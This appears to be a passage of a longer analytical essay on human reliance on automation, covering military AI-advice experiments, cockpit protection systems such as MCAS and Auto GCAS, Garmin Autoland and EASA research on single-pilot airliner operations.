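In one series of clips, participants were much less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera rather than a rifle. Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference in either series. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on what they saw. They also mention a simpler explanation, that they had told every participant the labels might be wrong.

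With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Based on the estimate and its standard error in the sharper version of the second series, correct labels could have multiplied the average odds of a good decision by anything from about 0.7 to 3.3. The labels may also have lacked the information the gunner needed. Software can recognise a rifle, but the gunner had to judge whether the person holding it was hostile, in an area full of armed civilians.

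Even so, the study is a useful warning both to people who expect military AI to prevent mistakes and to people who expect it to cause them, because both groups tend to assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Decision | What the researchers counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Is the aircraft friendly? | Changes of answer after advice | Most bias among people with a little AI background |
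| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 of those adults | Is the aircraft friendly? | Changes of answer, and whether they were right | Cadets followed less wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approve the strike? | Approvals | Human intelligence preferred, especially at high civilian cost |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot? | Correct decisions | No detectable effect of labels |

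The findings probably differ largely because participants could check different things. The Australian trainees could see the person and the object, so they had little need for a label. In the easier aircraft trials, participants could compare the picture with a guide, but only if they had learned the task well and worked quickly. Someone approving a strike usually cannot see the evidence behind the intelligence and has to judge the source. This would explain why more detail mattered so much to the Israeli participants.

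The consequences of a mistake also differed. In the aircraft task, calling an enemy friendly can be as deadly as the opposite mistake. With a strike, a person who distrusts the source can take the cautious option and refuse. Greater reluctance when civilian harm would be high might therefore show that people want better evidence before doing something irreversible. Adding cases in which refusing would also lead to deaths could test this.

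Time pressure makes checking harder, so it should increase reliance on advice. Participants in the aircraft study had only seconds, but they answered before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change their answers. None of the four studies compares the same decision with and without a deadline while keeping everything else constant.

The civilians also took the survey earlier, in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and that the main difference between the groups is the cadets' training.

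Their point about aircraft is sound, but it concerns the task and not the participants' readiness to accept advice from an AI. The point about the average person is weaker, because the civilians surveyed were university-educated people aged 25 or under, who were among the most likely to start using chatbots. Kahn and colleagues attribute some of the cadets' higher AI background to the new tools, but in Horowitz and Kahn's theory, more background can change a person's bias in either direction. The claim about training is an assumption, because the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The samples also differed in nationality, since all the cadets attended an American academy while the civilians came from nine countries. Surveying American students and cadets in the same month would remove the differences in timing and nationality.

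Finally, all four studies took place away from combat. Serhan (2024) reported in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare* that Israeli officers sometimes deferred to programs that suggested bombing targets. The Israeli participants in the experiments, however, preferred human intelligence. Both findings can be true, because a participant who considers a few scenarios and knows that researchers are watching has more reason to think about each one than an officer who has approved similar recommendations all week. An officer may also be following orders about how much to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, not the operator.

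### Tools for calibrating trust

A tool can make people trust a machine more without improving their judgement of its advice. Suppose an operator accepts half of a machine's correct advice and rejects 90% of its wrong advice, so *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9. A new display makes the operator accept more advice, right or wrong, and both measures become 0.7. Their sum is still 1.4, so the operator is no better at telling good advice from bad. The display may still be worthwhile if the machine is usually right, but simply telling the operator to accept more advice might have had the same effect. A display improves the operator's judgement only if it raises one measure by more than it lowers the other.

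#### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the machine's estimate of how likely each output is to be correct. This can help the operator see which outputs are more doubtful, which an average reliability figure cannot do. Suppose a program makes 1,000 identifications, rates 900 as 98% likely to be correct and 100 as 60% likely, and these ratings are accurate. About 18 of the first group and 40 of the second will be wrong. An operator who checks only the second group reviews a tenth of the output and could catch about 40 of the 58 errors.

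The display backfires if the operator stops checking everything else. The other 18 errors are all in cases marked 98% certain. Whether a 2% error rate is acceptable depends on the stakes, but it is 80 times the rate at which checking became worthwhile in the earlier example of the £2 check.

The percentages may also be wrong, particularly when the input is unlike the machine's training data. A program that was never trained on a certain type of airliner may label it a bomber with 98% confidence. Uninformative signals can still influence people: the cadets followed "extensively tested" advisers more often, although the advice was no better. Before adding a display, a buyer should therefore check that about 98% of the outputs marked 98% are correct in the conditions where the system will operate.

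#### Explanations

Explanations help most when they point the operator to evidence they can check. An operator who can see the tail can verify "Enemy, because the tail is square" in a second. An explanation like "Enemy, because the pattern matches known threats" may sound convincing even though it gives the operator nothing to look at.

Shereshevsky found that more information removed participants' preference for human intelligence. This is encouraging for people who worry that soldiers will reject useful systems, but less helpful for people who worry about bad strikes. Participants may have checked the extra detail and found it sound, or the detail may simply have made the AI look more professional. To tell which, an experiment would have to include plausible explanations for wrong recommendations and count how many people still accepted those recommendations.

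A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the designs most effective against automation bias get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Explanations also take time to read, so someone with seven seconds to identify an aircraft may do better to look at the aircraft instead.

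#### Showing failures in training

Practice with simulated failures helps operators recognise a breakdown. It can also calibrate their trust if trainers choose the conditions that produce most errors in service, so that operators learn, for example, to trust the machine in clear weather but check it in fog.

Training has to exaggerate how often machines fail. If a machine fails once in 10,000 outputs, a realistic exercise would almost never include a failure. A trainee who sees ten failures in 100 exercises learns what failures look like, but may also conclude that the machine is 1,000 times less reliable than it is. Research cited by Horowitz and Kahn indicates that a failure increases distrust even when a system is normally very reliable. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 paper on algorithm aversion also described people avoiding algorithms after seeing them err. Trainers should therefore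 give the real failure rate alongside the examples and let trainees see the machine correct some of their own mistakes.

A general warning that labels could be wrong is easier to give but probably less useful. Dobos and colleagues gave trainees such a warning, and with it a reason to ignore all labels, including the correct ones. The experiment had no group without the warning, so the size of its effect is unknown. A warning that said when labels were likely to be wrong would at least have given the trainees some basis for deciding which ones to trust.

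#### An independent first judgement

A system can hide its recommendation until the person has entered their own answer. The person then has to look at the evidence before the machine's answer can influence what they see. Any disagreement becomes visible, and the organisation can calculate *a* and *b* once it learns which answer was right.

But people may defend an answer simply because they have given it. Horowitz and Kahn cite experiments by Chong and colleagues (2022), who found that people with high confidence in themselves can unfairly reject a machine's advice. People can also blame themselves for bad results that the machine caused, and keep relying on it. A first judgement will therefore make some people too stubborn, while others will abandon a good answer as soon as the machine gives a different one. Even the pathologists who first made their own estimates of tumour cells sometimes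 dropped them for worse ones from the AI.

The method also depends on the person being good enough at the task. For the civilians who scored 52% in practice, a first judgement was close to a guess, and they would have gained more from further training than from having to commit to an answer. Even for skilled people the method takes time, because they have to do the whole task before they get any help. A radiologist usually has time for this, but an air-defence crew facing a missile may not. The crew could still use the method in exercises and in a sample of routine identifications, where a delay does no harm.

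## Who has the final say in the cockpit

A pilot can reject a machine's advice, but some aircraft have software that limits or reverses the pilot's control inputs. Airbus and Boeing disagree about how far such software should go. The difference matters only in the rare moments when either the pilot or the software is wrong and there is little time to find out which.

### Pulling up from a ridge

Imagine an airliner descending through cloud towards a ridge that the crew have not seen. An alarm sounds, and the pilot adds full thrust and pulls back as hard as possible. Pulling this hard may stall the wing or put more load on the airframe than its design allows.

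Airbus sets hard limits. While its flight computers are working normally, they prevent the aircraft from stalling or exceeding a load of about 2.5 g (2.5 times its weight), however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. Kahn and colleagues describe Boeing's limits as soft. The aircraft warns the pilot, and on Boeing's computer-controlled models the control column also becomes harder to pull, but a pilot who keeps pulling can take the aircraft past these limits.

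Airbus's hard limit guards against a startled pilot who pulls too far. The pilot can hold the stick fully back and get close to the best climb the wing can give, without having to watch for a stall. Boeing's soft limit lets the pilot override it in an emergency that the engineers did not foresee, such as when avoiding a ridge means bending the airframe.

How much is this freedom worth? In the first few seconds of a pull-up from level flight, the height gained is roughly

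h = ½ (n − 1) g t²

where *n* is the load in multiples of the aircraft's weight, *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and *t* is the time in seconds. After three seconds, an aircraft pulling 2.5 g has gained about 66 metres and one pulling 3 g about 88 metres. Those 22 metres might clear the ridge.

But the wing can produce the extra load only at high speed. The greatest load it can produce before it stalls, in g, is (V ÷ Vₛ)², where V is the aircraft's speed and Vₛ is its stalling speed in level flight. An aircraft that stalls at 150 knots cannot reach 2.5 g below about 237 knots, because the wing stalls first. Pulling past that point reduces lift, so at these lower speeds a Boeing pilot gains nothing from the extra freedom and has to find the edge of the stall by feel, while an Airbus pilot can rely on the computers to find it.

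Hard limits also depend on good data. On Air France 447, stall protection disappeared when the computers lost reliable airspeed data. False data could also trigger the protection when the aircraft is flying normally, pushing the nose down.

Airbus's and Boeing's written principles both leave the pilot in charge in ordinary flight, and are closer than the companies' reputations suggest. Kahn and colleagues reprint an FAA summary in which Airbus says that automation must not work against the pilot inside the normal flight envelope, except when safety absolutely requires it. Boeing's list calls the pilot the "final authority" and treats automation as an aid, not a replacement.

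### What accident records can show

Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither philosophy is inherently better, since both makers have good safety records and either philosophy can work if design, training and operations all follow it. The safety records suggest that neither is disastrous, but they cannot show which is better.

Accidents in which a control limit affects the outcome are too rare to show which design is safer. Suppose one design led to an average of five such accidents per decade and the other to half as many. By chance alone, the safer design would still have at least as many accidents as the other in about 23% of decades. The fleets also differ in age, routes and airlines, and most pilots fly only one maker's aircraft, so their training differs too. Accident records omit crashes that a limit prevented.

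Airlines' flight data would be more useful because they could show how often pilots reach a limit and what happens next. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are not good evidence against soft limits, because the software involved did not behave like a soft limit.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in reshaped housings. The engines and housings tended to push the nose higher in some conditions when it was already high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, explains that Boeing responded with aerodynamic changes and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing first intended MCAS for medium speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

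As first delivered, MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. In those conditions, it activated if either of the two sensors showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It then turned the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down, and turned it back when the reading fell.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they did so, MCAS moved the nose down again. This made sense when the reading was correct, because lowering the nose would reduce the angle and end the cycle. If a sensor was stuck at a high value, pilots could end the cycle only by disconnecting the stabiliser's motor or extending the flaps.

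Boeing told pilots almost nothing about MCAS and left it out of the manual. According to the magazine Flying, the company omitted specific training because it assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving. The existing procedure for runaway trim was to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic thrust, set two switches to "cutout" and trim by hand.

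### What Boeing assumed and what the crews faced

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would readily notice the resulting movement, oppose it with the normal controls, trim at once to relieve the force on the column, and follow the procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

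Boeing checked how test pilots reacted in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the pilots saw none of the other warnings that such a reading would cause.

Three crews met the real fault, on two aircraft. The table follows the NTSB's account, which draws on the preliminary accident reports.

| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | What happened | Outcome |
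|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | The crew countered several nose-down movements. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the power back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again | The crew trimmed by hand and landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | After an early pause with the flaps out, MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements | The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people |
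| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | The crew used the cutout switches after the second movement but still had to pull constantly to stay level. The switches were apparently back on shortly before the end, and MCAS moved the nose down again | The aircraft crashed near Ejere, killing 157 people |

On all three flights, the false reading also triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and it set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The shaking started at or just after take-off. By the time the nose began to drop, the pilots were already dealing with a stall warning and unreliable instruments, each with its own explanation and checklist.

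The Ethiopian crew knew more than the Lion Air crews. After the first crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, so ignorance of the procedure cannot fully explain the second crash. By then the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, and the switches stopped its motor but did not move it back.

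The NTSB concluded that the three crews each responded differently and that none reacted as Boeing had assumed. In its view, Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the certification assumptions and what the crews experienced, Flight Safety Foundation reported. The agency asked the FAA to make manufacturers of the MAX and other airliners account for all the alerts a failure could cause, and to require displays on these aircraft that help pilots see which action to take first.

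This finding concerns the certification process, so it does not settle how much each crew's actions, maintenance or training contributed. But it undermines the common defence of the design that competent pilots would have coped. Even the crew that landed safely let MCAS act several times before using the switches. In the earlier takeover formula, Boeing had assumed almost no time for noticing and understanding the fault.

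### Did pilots still have the final authority?

MCAS nominally complied with Boeing's rule, because pilots could trim against it or cut off its power. Kahn and colleagues claim only that the poor communication may have violated another Boeing principle, that designers should build on pilots' past training and experience.

MCAS seems to have limited pilots' authority more seriously than a soft limit does. A pilot can override a soft limit, but MCAS gave way for only five seconds before repeating its command, on average at least once every 18 seconds during the worst six minutes of Lion Air 610. Pilots can also feel a soft limit through the column and know what it is, whereas MCAS acted through the tail and nothing in the cockpit identified it. Pilots cannot exercise final authority over a system if they don't know there is something to overrule. To stop MCAS for good, they had to disconnect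 all electric trim, a drastic step for someone who has not yet diagnosed the problem.

MCAS would have failed Airbus's test too, since on these flights it worked against the pilots when safety did not require it.

### A machine that watches the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, reverses the roles of supervisory control. The pilot flies the fighter, and the software intervenes only if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

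Fighter pilots particularly need automatic protection against hitting the ground. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make them lose consciousness. They can also lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target until it is too late to climb. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

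The software combines the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says it scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The autopilot then returns control to the pilot. The prediction has to allow for the height the aircraft will lose during the recovery.

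A simplified example shows how late the recovery can start. A fighter diving at 30° and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. If it needs two seconds to roll upright, it loses 250 metres before the pull begins. The pull uses roughly another

v²(1 − cos 30°) ÷ 4g ≈ 210 metres

because a 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. The recovery must therefore begin about 460 metres above the ground, 3.7 seconds before impact. A warning that gave the pilot five more seconds to react would have to come at nearly 1,100 metres, where a pilot making a deliberate attack may still be in full control.

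Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the version for the F-35, a newer fighter, does prompt the pilot to act first, takes temporary control if there is no response, and then returns control. Pilots can override the F-16 version or add to its recovery manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin describes an unconscious student pilot who came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

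AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* quotes a pilot who blacked out in an F-16 in May 2016 and remembered "just waking up and hearing 'recover.'" Training in monitoring or takeover could not have helped him while he was unconscious.

### Lives saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, figures that a company executive gave as a minimum in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Before the system entered service, officials quoted by DefenceTalk projected that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. By the company's count, it has already saved more people than projected and nearly as many aircraft.

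These counts come from the maker, and each one depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is more certain for an unconscious pilot than for a distracted one, who might have looked up in time. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. A count of saves cannot confirm that percentage, because it leaves out any fatal crashes that happened despite the system.

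Other buyers seem convinced of Auto GCAS's value. It reached the F-35 in 2019, Israel is fitting it to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that two of the US Navy's main carrier aircraft will get it too.

### Nuisance activations and trust

A nuisance activation is a recovery that begins when the pilot is in no danger. In a fighter, it can ruin an attack or send the aircraft towards another in its formation.

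Nuisance activations could outnumber saves even at a low rate. If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year for 12 years, they would fly 1.44 million hours, and 12 saves in that time would be one every 120,000 hours. With one nuisance activation every 1,000 hours, there would be 120 nuisance activations for every save, and most pilots would know the system only from its mistakes. The hours and the nuisance rate here are invented, but the imbalance explains why the designers wanted the recovery to start so late. Starting late leaves a smaller margin for errors in the map or the aircraft's position.

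Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues studied how pilots came to trust Auto GCAS. Test pilots' trust depended on removing nuisance activations, making the recovery resemble what a pilot would do, and training that let them see the system work. In a later field study that Lyons co-wrote, serving F-16 pilots generally trusted the system but were somewhat sceptical of it, and reports of lives saved increased their trust.

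The field study also raised the possibility that a cockpit cue showing how close a recovery was might change how pilots flew. If pilots used the cue to fly lower than they otherwise would, they would be trading some of the safety margin for performance. Comparing recorded heights before and after squadrons received the system would test this better than interviews.

Pilots never delegate work to Auto GCAS, which gives it an advantage over most of the automation that makes people complacent. A pilot who forgets it is there still has to fly the aircraft, and so keeps exercising the skills and awareness that flying requires.

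### Emergency landing in small aircraft

Many small aircraft fly with one pilot, and if the pilot collapses, the passengers usually cannot land the plane. Garmin's Autoland can take over the whole flight. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot does not touch the controls for some time or the cabin loses pressure. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes how the system chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions, lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

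Regulators first certified Garmin Autoland in 2020. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft have the system, and *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded activation in a real emergency.

On 20 December 2025, a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. The pressure loss triggered Autoland, and the pilots left it on. The operator's chief executive said they were in cloud and ice over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. Autoland landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

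The pilots' decision made them humans on the loop. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can deactivate the system at any point. But the operator called the system's functions "binary (all-or-nothing)". The crew could not, for example, take back the radio while the system handled the landing, and had to try to communicate within the system's constraints.

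This caused confusion on the ground. The system repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation", which was false, and the tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no working radio. The controller cleared the runway anyway, so the mistake did no harm. In a different emergency, a similar mistake could lead controllers to stop calling a crew who were able to answer.

One successful flight is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of passing the same test. Garmin's certification tests are therefore more important evidence. But this crew used the system to reduce their workload, which shows that pilots may want an emergency system for reasons its designers did not put first.

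### When should a machine be able to overrule a pilot?

A machine that overrules pilots is easiest to accept if it intervenes late and only in narrowly defined situations, shows what it is doing, and is easy to cancel.

An automated system's trigger conditions can look narrow in the specification but be met too often in practice. MCAS activated only in manual flight, with the flaps retracted and a high angle of attack, a combination that is rare in normal service. But one broken sensor could falsely indicate a high angle of attack right after take-off, when the other two conditions were easily met. Engineers therefore have to ask how often bad data could trigger the system, as well as how often the real emergency occurs.

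An automatic system that acts late leaves the pilot in control for as long as possible, but gives the pilot little time to correct it. A pilot has only a moment to judge whether an Auto GCAS recovery is sensible, so they need to know beforehand what it will do. Air Force Reserve Command quotes pilots whose squadron briefed them on how the system would behave. The 737 MAX crews had no such briefing before the first crash, so a light marked "MCAS" would have meant little to them.

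A pilot should be able to cancel the automation with one obvious action, and it should stay off until the pilot turns it back on. The trim switches stopped MCAS with one obvious action, but it could then restart on its own. The cutout switches kept it off, but using them was not quite a single, obvious action. Pilots cannot override Airbus's hard limits by pulling harder, which is defensible only because the limits are predictable and the computers seldom apply them unnecessarily.

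The harm a mistaken override can do matters at least as much. If Auto GCAS acts on a false prediction, the aircraft climbs away from the ground, which is usually safe even if it disrupts the exercise. When MCAS acted on a false reading soon after take-off, it pushed an airliner's nose down towards the ground. A system whose errors endanger the aircraft needs better sensors and a much easier way for pilots to stop it than one whose errors are usually safe.

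## Replacing the second pilot in airliners

An emergency system that lands a small aircraft when its pilot is unconscious does one part of a co-pilot's job. If software could do the rest, an airliner would need only one pilot. Replacing the second pilot with software is the most literal test of the co-pilot comparison, and aircraft makers have asked Europe's regulator to consider it.

International rules require at least two pilots in a large commercial aircraft, as Harris (2022) notes in *Single-Pilot Airline Operations*. In the 1950s, a crew also included a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's Bosnian-language article *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Supporters of smaller crews see the co-pilot as the next position to remove. Unlike the earlier cuts, this would leave no second person in the cockpit to check the pilot.

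### What the software would have to do

*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study for EASA, lists automatic functions that some aircraft already have. The table compares such functions with what a human co-pilot does.

| Function | Human co-pilot | Software now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the work | Handles the radio, checklists and calculations | Flies the route, displays the steps for many faults, lands | Judgement when a situation changes quickly |
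| Cross-checking | Confirms settings and decisions independently | Can check some predictable tasks | A check on decisions, such as where to divert |
| Challenging an error | Calls out a deviation and can take control | Warns of specific dangers, and on some aircraft steers away from other traffic | Questioning a plan that breaks no limit but is still wrong |
| Covering incapacity | Notices the problem and lands | Descends if the cabin loses pressure, and on some small aircraft lands by itself | Noticing that a pilot is confused or half asleep |
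| Staying alert | Keeps the other pilot company and watches for drowsiness | Eye trackers measure blinking and eyelid closure | Reliability in all light and with sunglasses |

Checking your own work is a poor substitute for having a colleague check it. Airline pilots in one of EASA's experiments gave the example of a pilot who reads a controller's heading back correctly and then sets a different one. The controller has heard the right number, so only a person looking at the panel can catch the mistake, and the lapse that caused it may also keep the pilot from seeing it. Software could compare the heading set with the one instructed if the instruction arrived as text over a data link, but some airspace has no such link.

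Sudden collapse is the best-known reason for having a second pilot, but it happens less than once in a million flight hours. Subtle incapacitation is far more common. Pilots surveyed for the EASA project reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, though this probably includes severe fatigue. At that rate, it would affect about one in 200 periods in which a pilot spends two and a half hours alone at the controls. The survey figure is rough because it relies on memory and on who chose to answer, and it leaves out cases that colleagues missed.

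*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites a 1971 simulation in which pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Software replacing the second pilot would have to detect it as quickly, and the researchers found no single instrument that measures every kind of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would then discover a problem after seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

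### Two proposals

In *extended minimum-crew operations*, two pilots handle the departure and arrival, but during the cruise one sleeps while the other flies alone. Very long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and manufacturers hope this arrangement will reduce the number needed. European guidance already allows a pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The proposal would let one pilot fly alone for two to two and a half hours.

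In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly from take-off to landing, with help from automation or from an operator on the ground. EASA treats this as a possible later stage and requires either arrangement to be at least as safe as two pilots flying together.

According to Forbes BiH, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine whether one pilot could fly a commercial aircraft. EASA later commissioned a research consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The consortium reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

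### NASA's one-pilot flights

NASA and the FAA had already compared crews of different sizes in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, as Werfelman (2018) reports in *Cutting Back?* Thirty-six airline pilots flew from Denver to Albuquerque in pairs, alone, or in pairs where one pilot rested during the cruise behind a device that blocked the sights and sounds of the flight. Some flights were normal, while others included one of six problems, such as a fuel leak, unreliable airspeed readings or a runaway rudder trim.

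Every pilot landed safely, even when flying alone. But the lone pilots had a significantly higher workload when something failed, and they dropped tasks to cope. Two-pilot crews followed checklists more consistently and accurately, and kept closer to the intended flight path. They also had more combined knowledge, for example that Grand Junction in Colorado was a suitable airport, which few crews would think of.

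The safe landings are too few to rule out a crash rate that would be intolerable for an airline. Even if all 36 pilots had flown all six failures alone, 216 safe landings would still be compatible with a crash rate of about 1.4%, or one in every 72 failures.

Pilots rated single-pilot flight as unacceptable even when nothing went wrong. These ratings are weaker evidence than the dropped tasks, since airline pilots are used to flying in pairs and have jobs to protect. The experiment also used a present-day cockpit designed for two people, so it shows the effect of removing the co-pilot without adding anything to do the co-pilot's work, which no manufacturer proposes.

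### Waking the captain

EASA's researchers tested the cruise proposal in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe how nine captains left the cockpit for a briefing room or coffee bar while their co-pilots flew on. The two scenarios were a passenger's gradually worsening illness and the failure of two hydraulic systems. When the co-pilot called for help, the captain returned within about two minutes, but was not supposed to act or join in decisions for 15 minutes, to simulate recovery from sleep.

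Most of the co-pilots coped, and all of them worked alone through the actions for the hydraulic failure. Several credited the A350's automation, saying that the task would have been much harder in an older aircraft. Three rated their mental workload between 8 and 10, at or near their limit. In one run, a co-pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because another warning sounded. He later attributed the mistake to his high workload.

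A colleague can also help a pilot find a mistake without noticing it first. In one case, a co-pilot decided to divert to an airport, not knowing it had closed, and realised his error while explaining the decision to the captain. The researchers suggest that a pilot flying alone could explain problems aloud to a rubber duck. This may well help, but a duck can't question a wrong explanation as a colleague could.

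The captains broke the 15-minute rule in five of the nine medical emergencies and six of the nine hydraulic failures. Breaking it is risky because grogginess after waking, known as *sleep inertia*, can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery badly. A procedure that depends on a captain watching a co-pilot struggle for 15 minutes will probably fail when passengers' lives are at risk.

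The A350 captains had not slept, so a smaller experiment in an A320 simulator tested the effect of waking from sleep. In three crews, the resting pilot had to wake early and deal with an engine fire about three minutes later. In two others, the fire came well after a planned awakening. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, found no difference in how quickly the two groups responded, but five crews are too few to rule out a large difference. One of the three pilots who woke early judged himself unfit to help, and his captain dealt with the fire alone.

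Even the pilots who stayed awake reported more fatigue and boredom while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots arrived at three in the morning and began the test at six, which was hard on them, but long-haul pilots often work at such hours.

### EASA's verdict

The project concluded in 2025 that nobody could show that the cruise proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots. Detecting incapacity, staying awake, recovering from sleep and cross-checking were all unsolved problems.

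If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time. The pilot at the controls must also stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours.

Despite the verdict, researchers did not show that the proposal was dangerous. Neither simulator experiment could estimate an accident rate, and the A350 trial had no comparison group of crews who stayed together throughout. The manufacturers had also withheld details of the systems meant to make up for the missing pilot. Airbus had said that its design should manage drowsiness, simplify the cockpit, reduce errors and allow a safe toilet break, but had not explained how. EASA was right to put the burden of proof on the companies that want the change,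 and they could help to meet it by letting outsiders test these systems.

Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for equipment and training with no clear saving unless regulators let pilots work longer hours because of in-flight rest, and they saw no sign that regulators would. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, says that longer working hours are the aim. If regulators did allow them, some flights could reach their destination legally only if the rest period went as planned. Pilots in the A350 trial feared that waking a colleague early would then mean giving up on the destination, which would give a tired pilot a reason not to ask for help.

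### Alone for the whole flight

Single-pilot operations are harder because there is no second pilot to wake. If the pilot collapses just after take-off or just before landing, the system has to detect it almost at once and keep control. In American accident data from the 1980s, the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely in 51 cases of incapacity on scheduled airline flights, while 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot aircraft. The contrast may be exaggerated, since a lone pilot's brief illness probably appears in accident data only if the aircraft crashes, and those aircraft could not land themselves.

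Rutten and colleagues conclude that to replace the co-pilot safely, engineers would have to automate most of the captain's work too. An airliner that can survive the loss of its only pilot must be able to fly, choose an airport and land without one. The pilot would then mostly watch, but would have to make a sudden decision when something unexpected happened. People do this job badly, and Bainbridge described it in 1983.

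Moving the second pilot to the ground could avoid some of this. *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* (Johnson, 2015) describes NASA research on ground operators who took over a flight they had not been following. With suitable displays, they could help immediately, and the study found no evidence that their lack of prior involvement increased their workload. This counts against the assumption that a helper must have followed the flight from the start, at least for the diversions NASA tested.

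Replacing the second pilot with a ground operator saves money only if each operator is shared among several flights, because otherwise the airline would still be paying two people per aircraft. Sharing works if emergencies come one at a time, but a snowstorm that closes an airport could force five of the operator's flights to divert at once. The radio link also has to withstand failure and attack. The ground operator may have had nothing to do for hours and can be as bored as the pilot.

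### Rules and interests in 2026

After the 2025 verdict, EASA shifted its rulemaking towards "smart cockpit" technology for aircraft that still have two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) described this as a pause, and FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association also considered the idea of smaller crews stalled "for the time being". EASA has left open a return to that idea, but only if the new technology first proves its worth in normal service.

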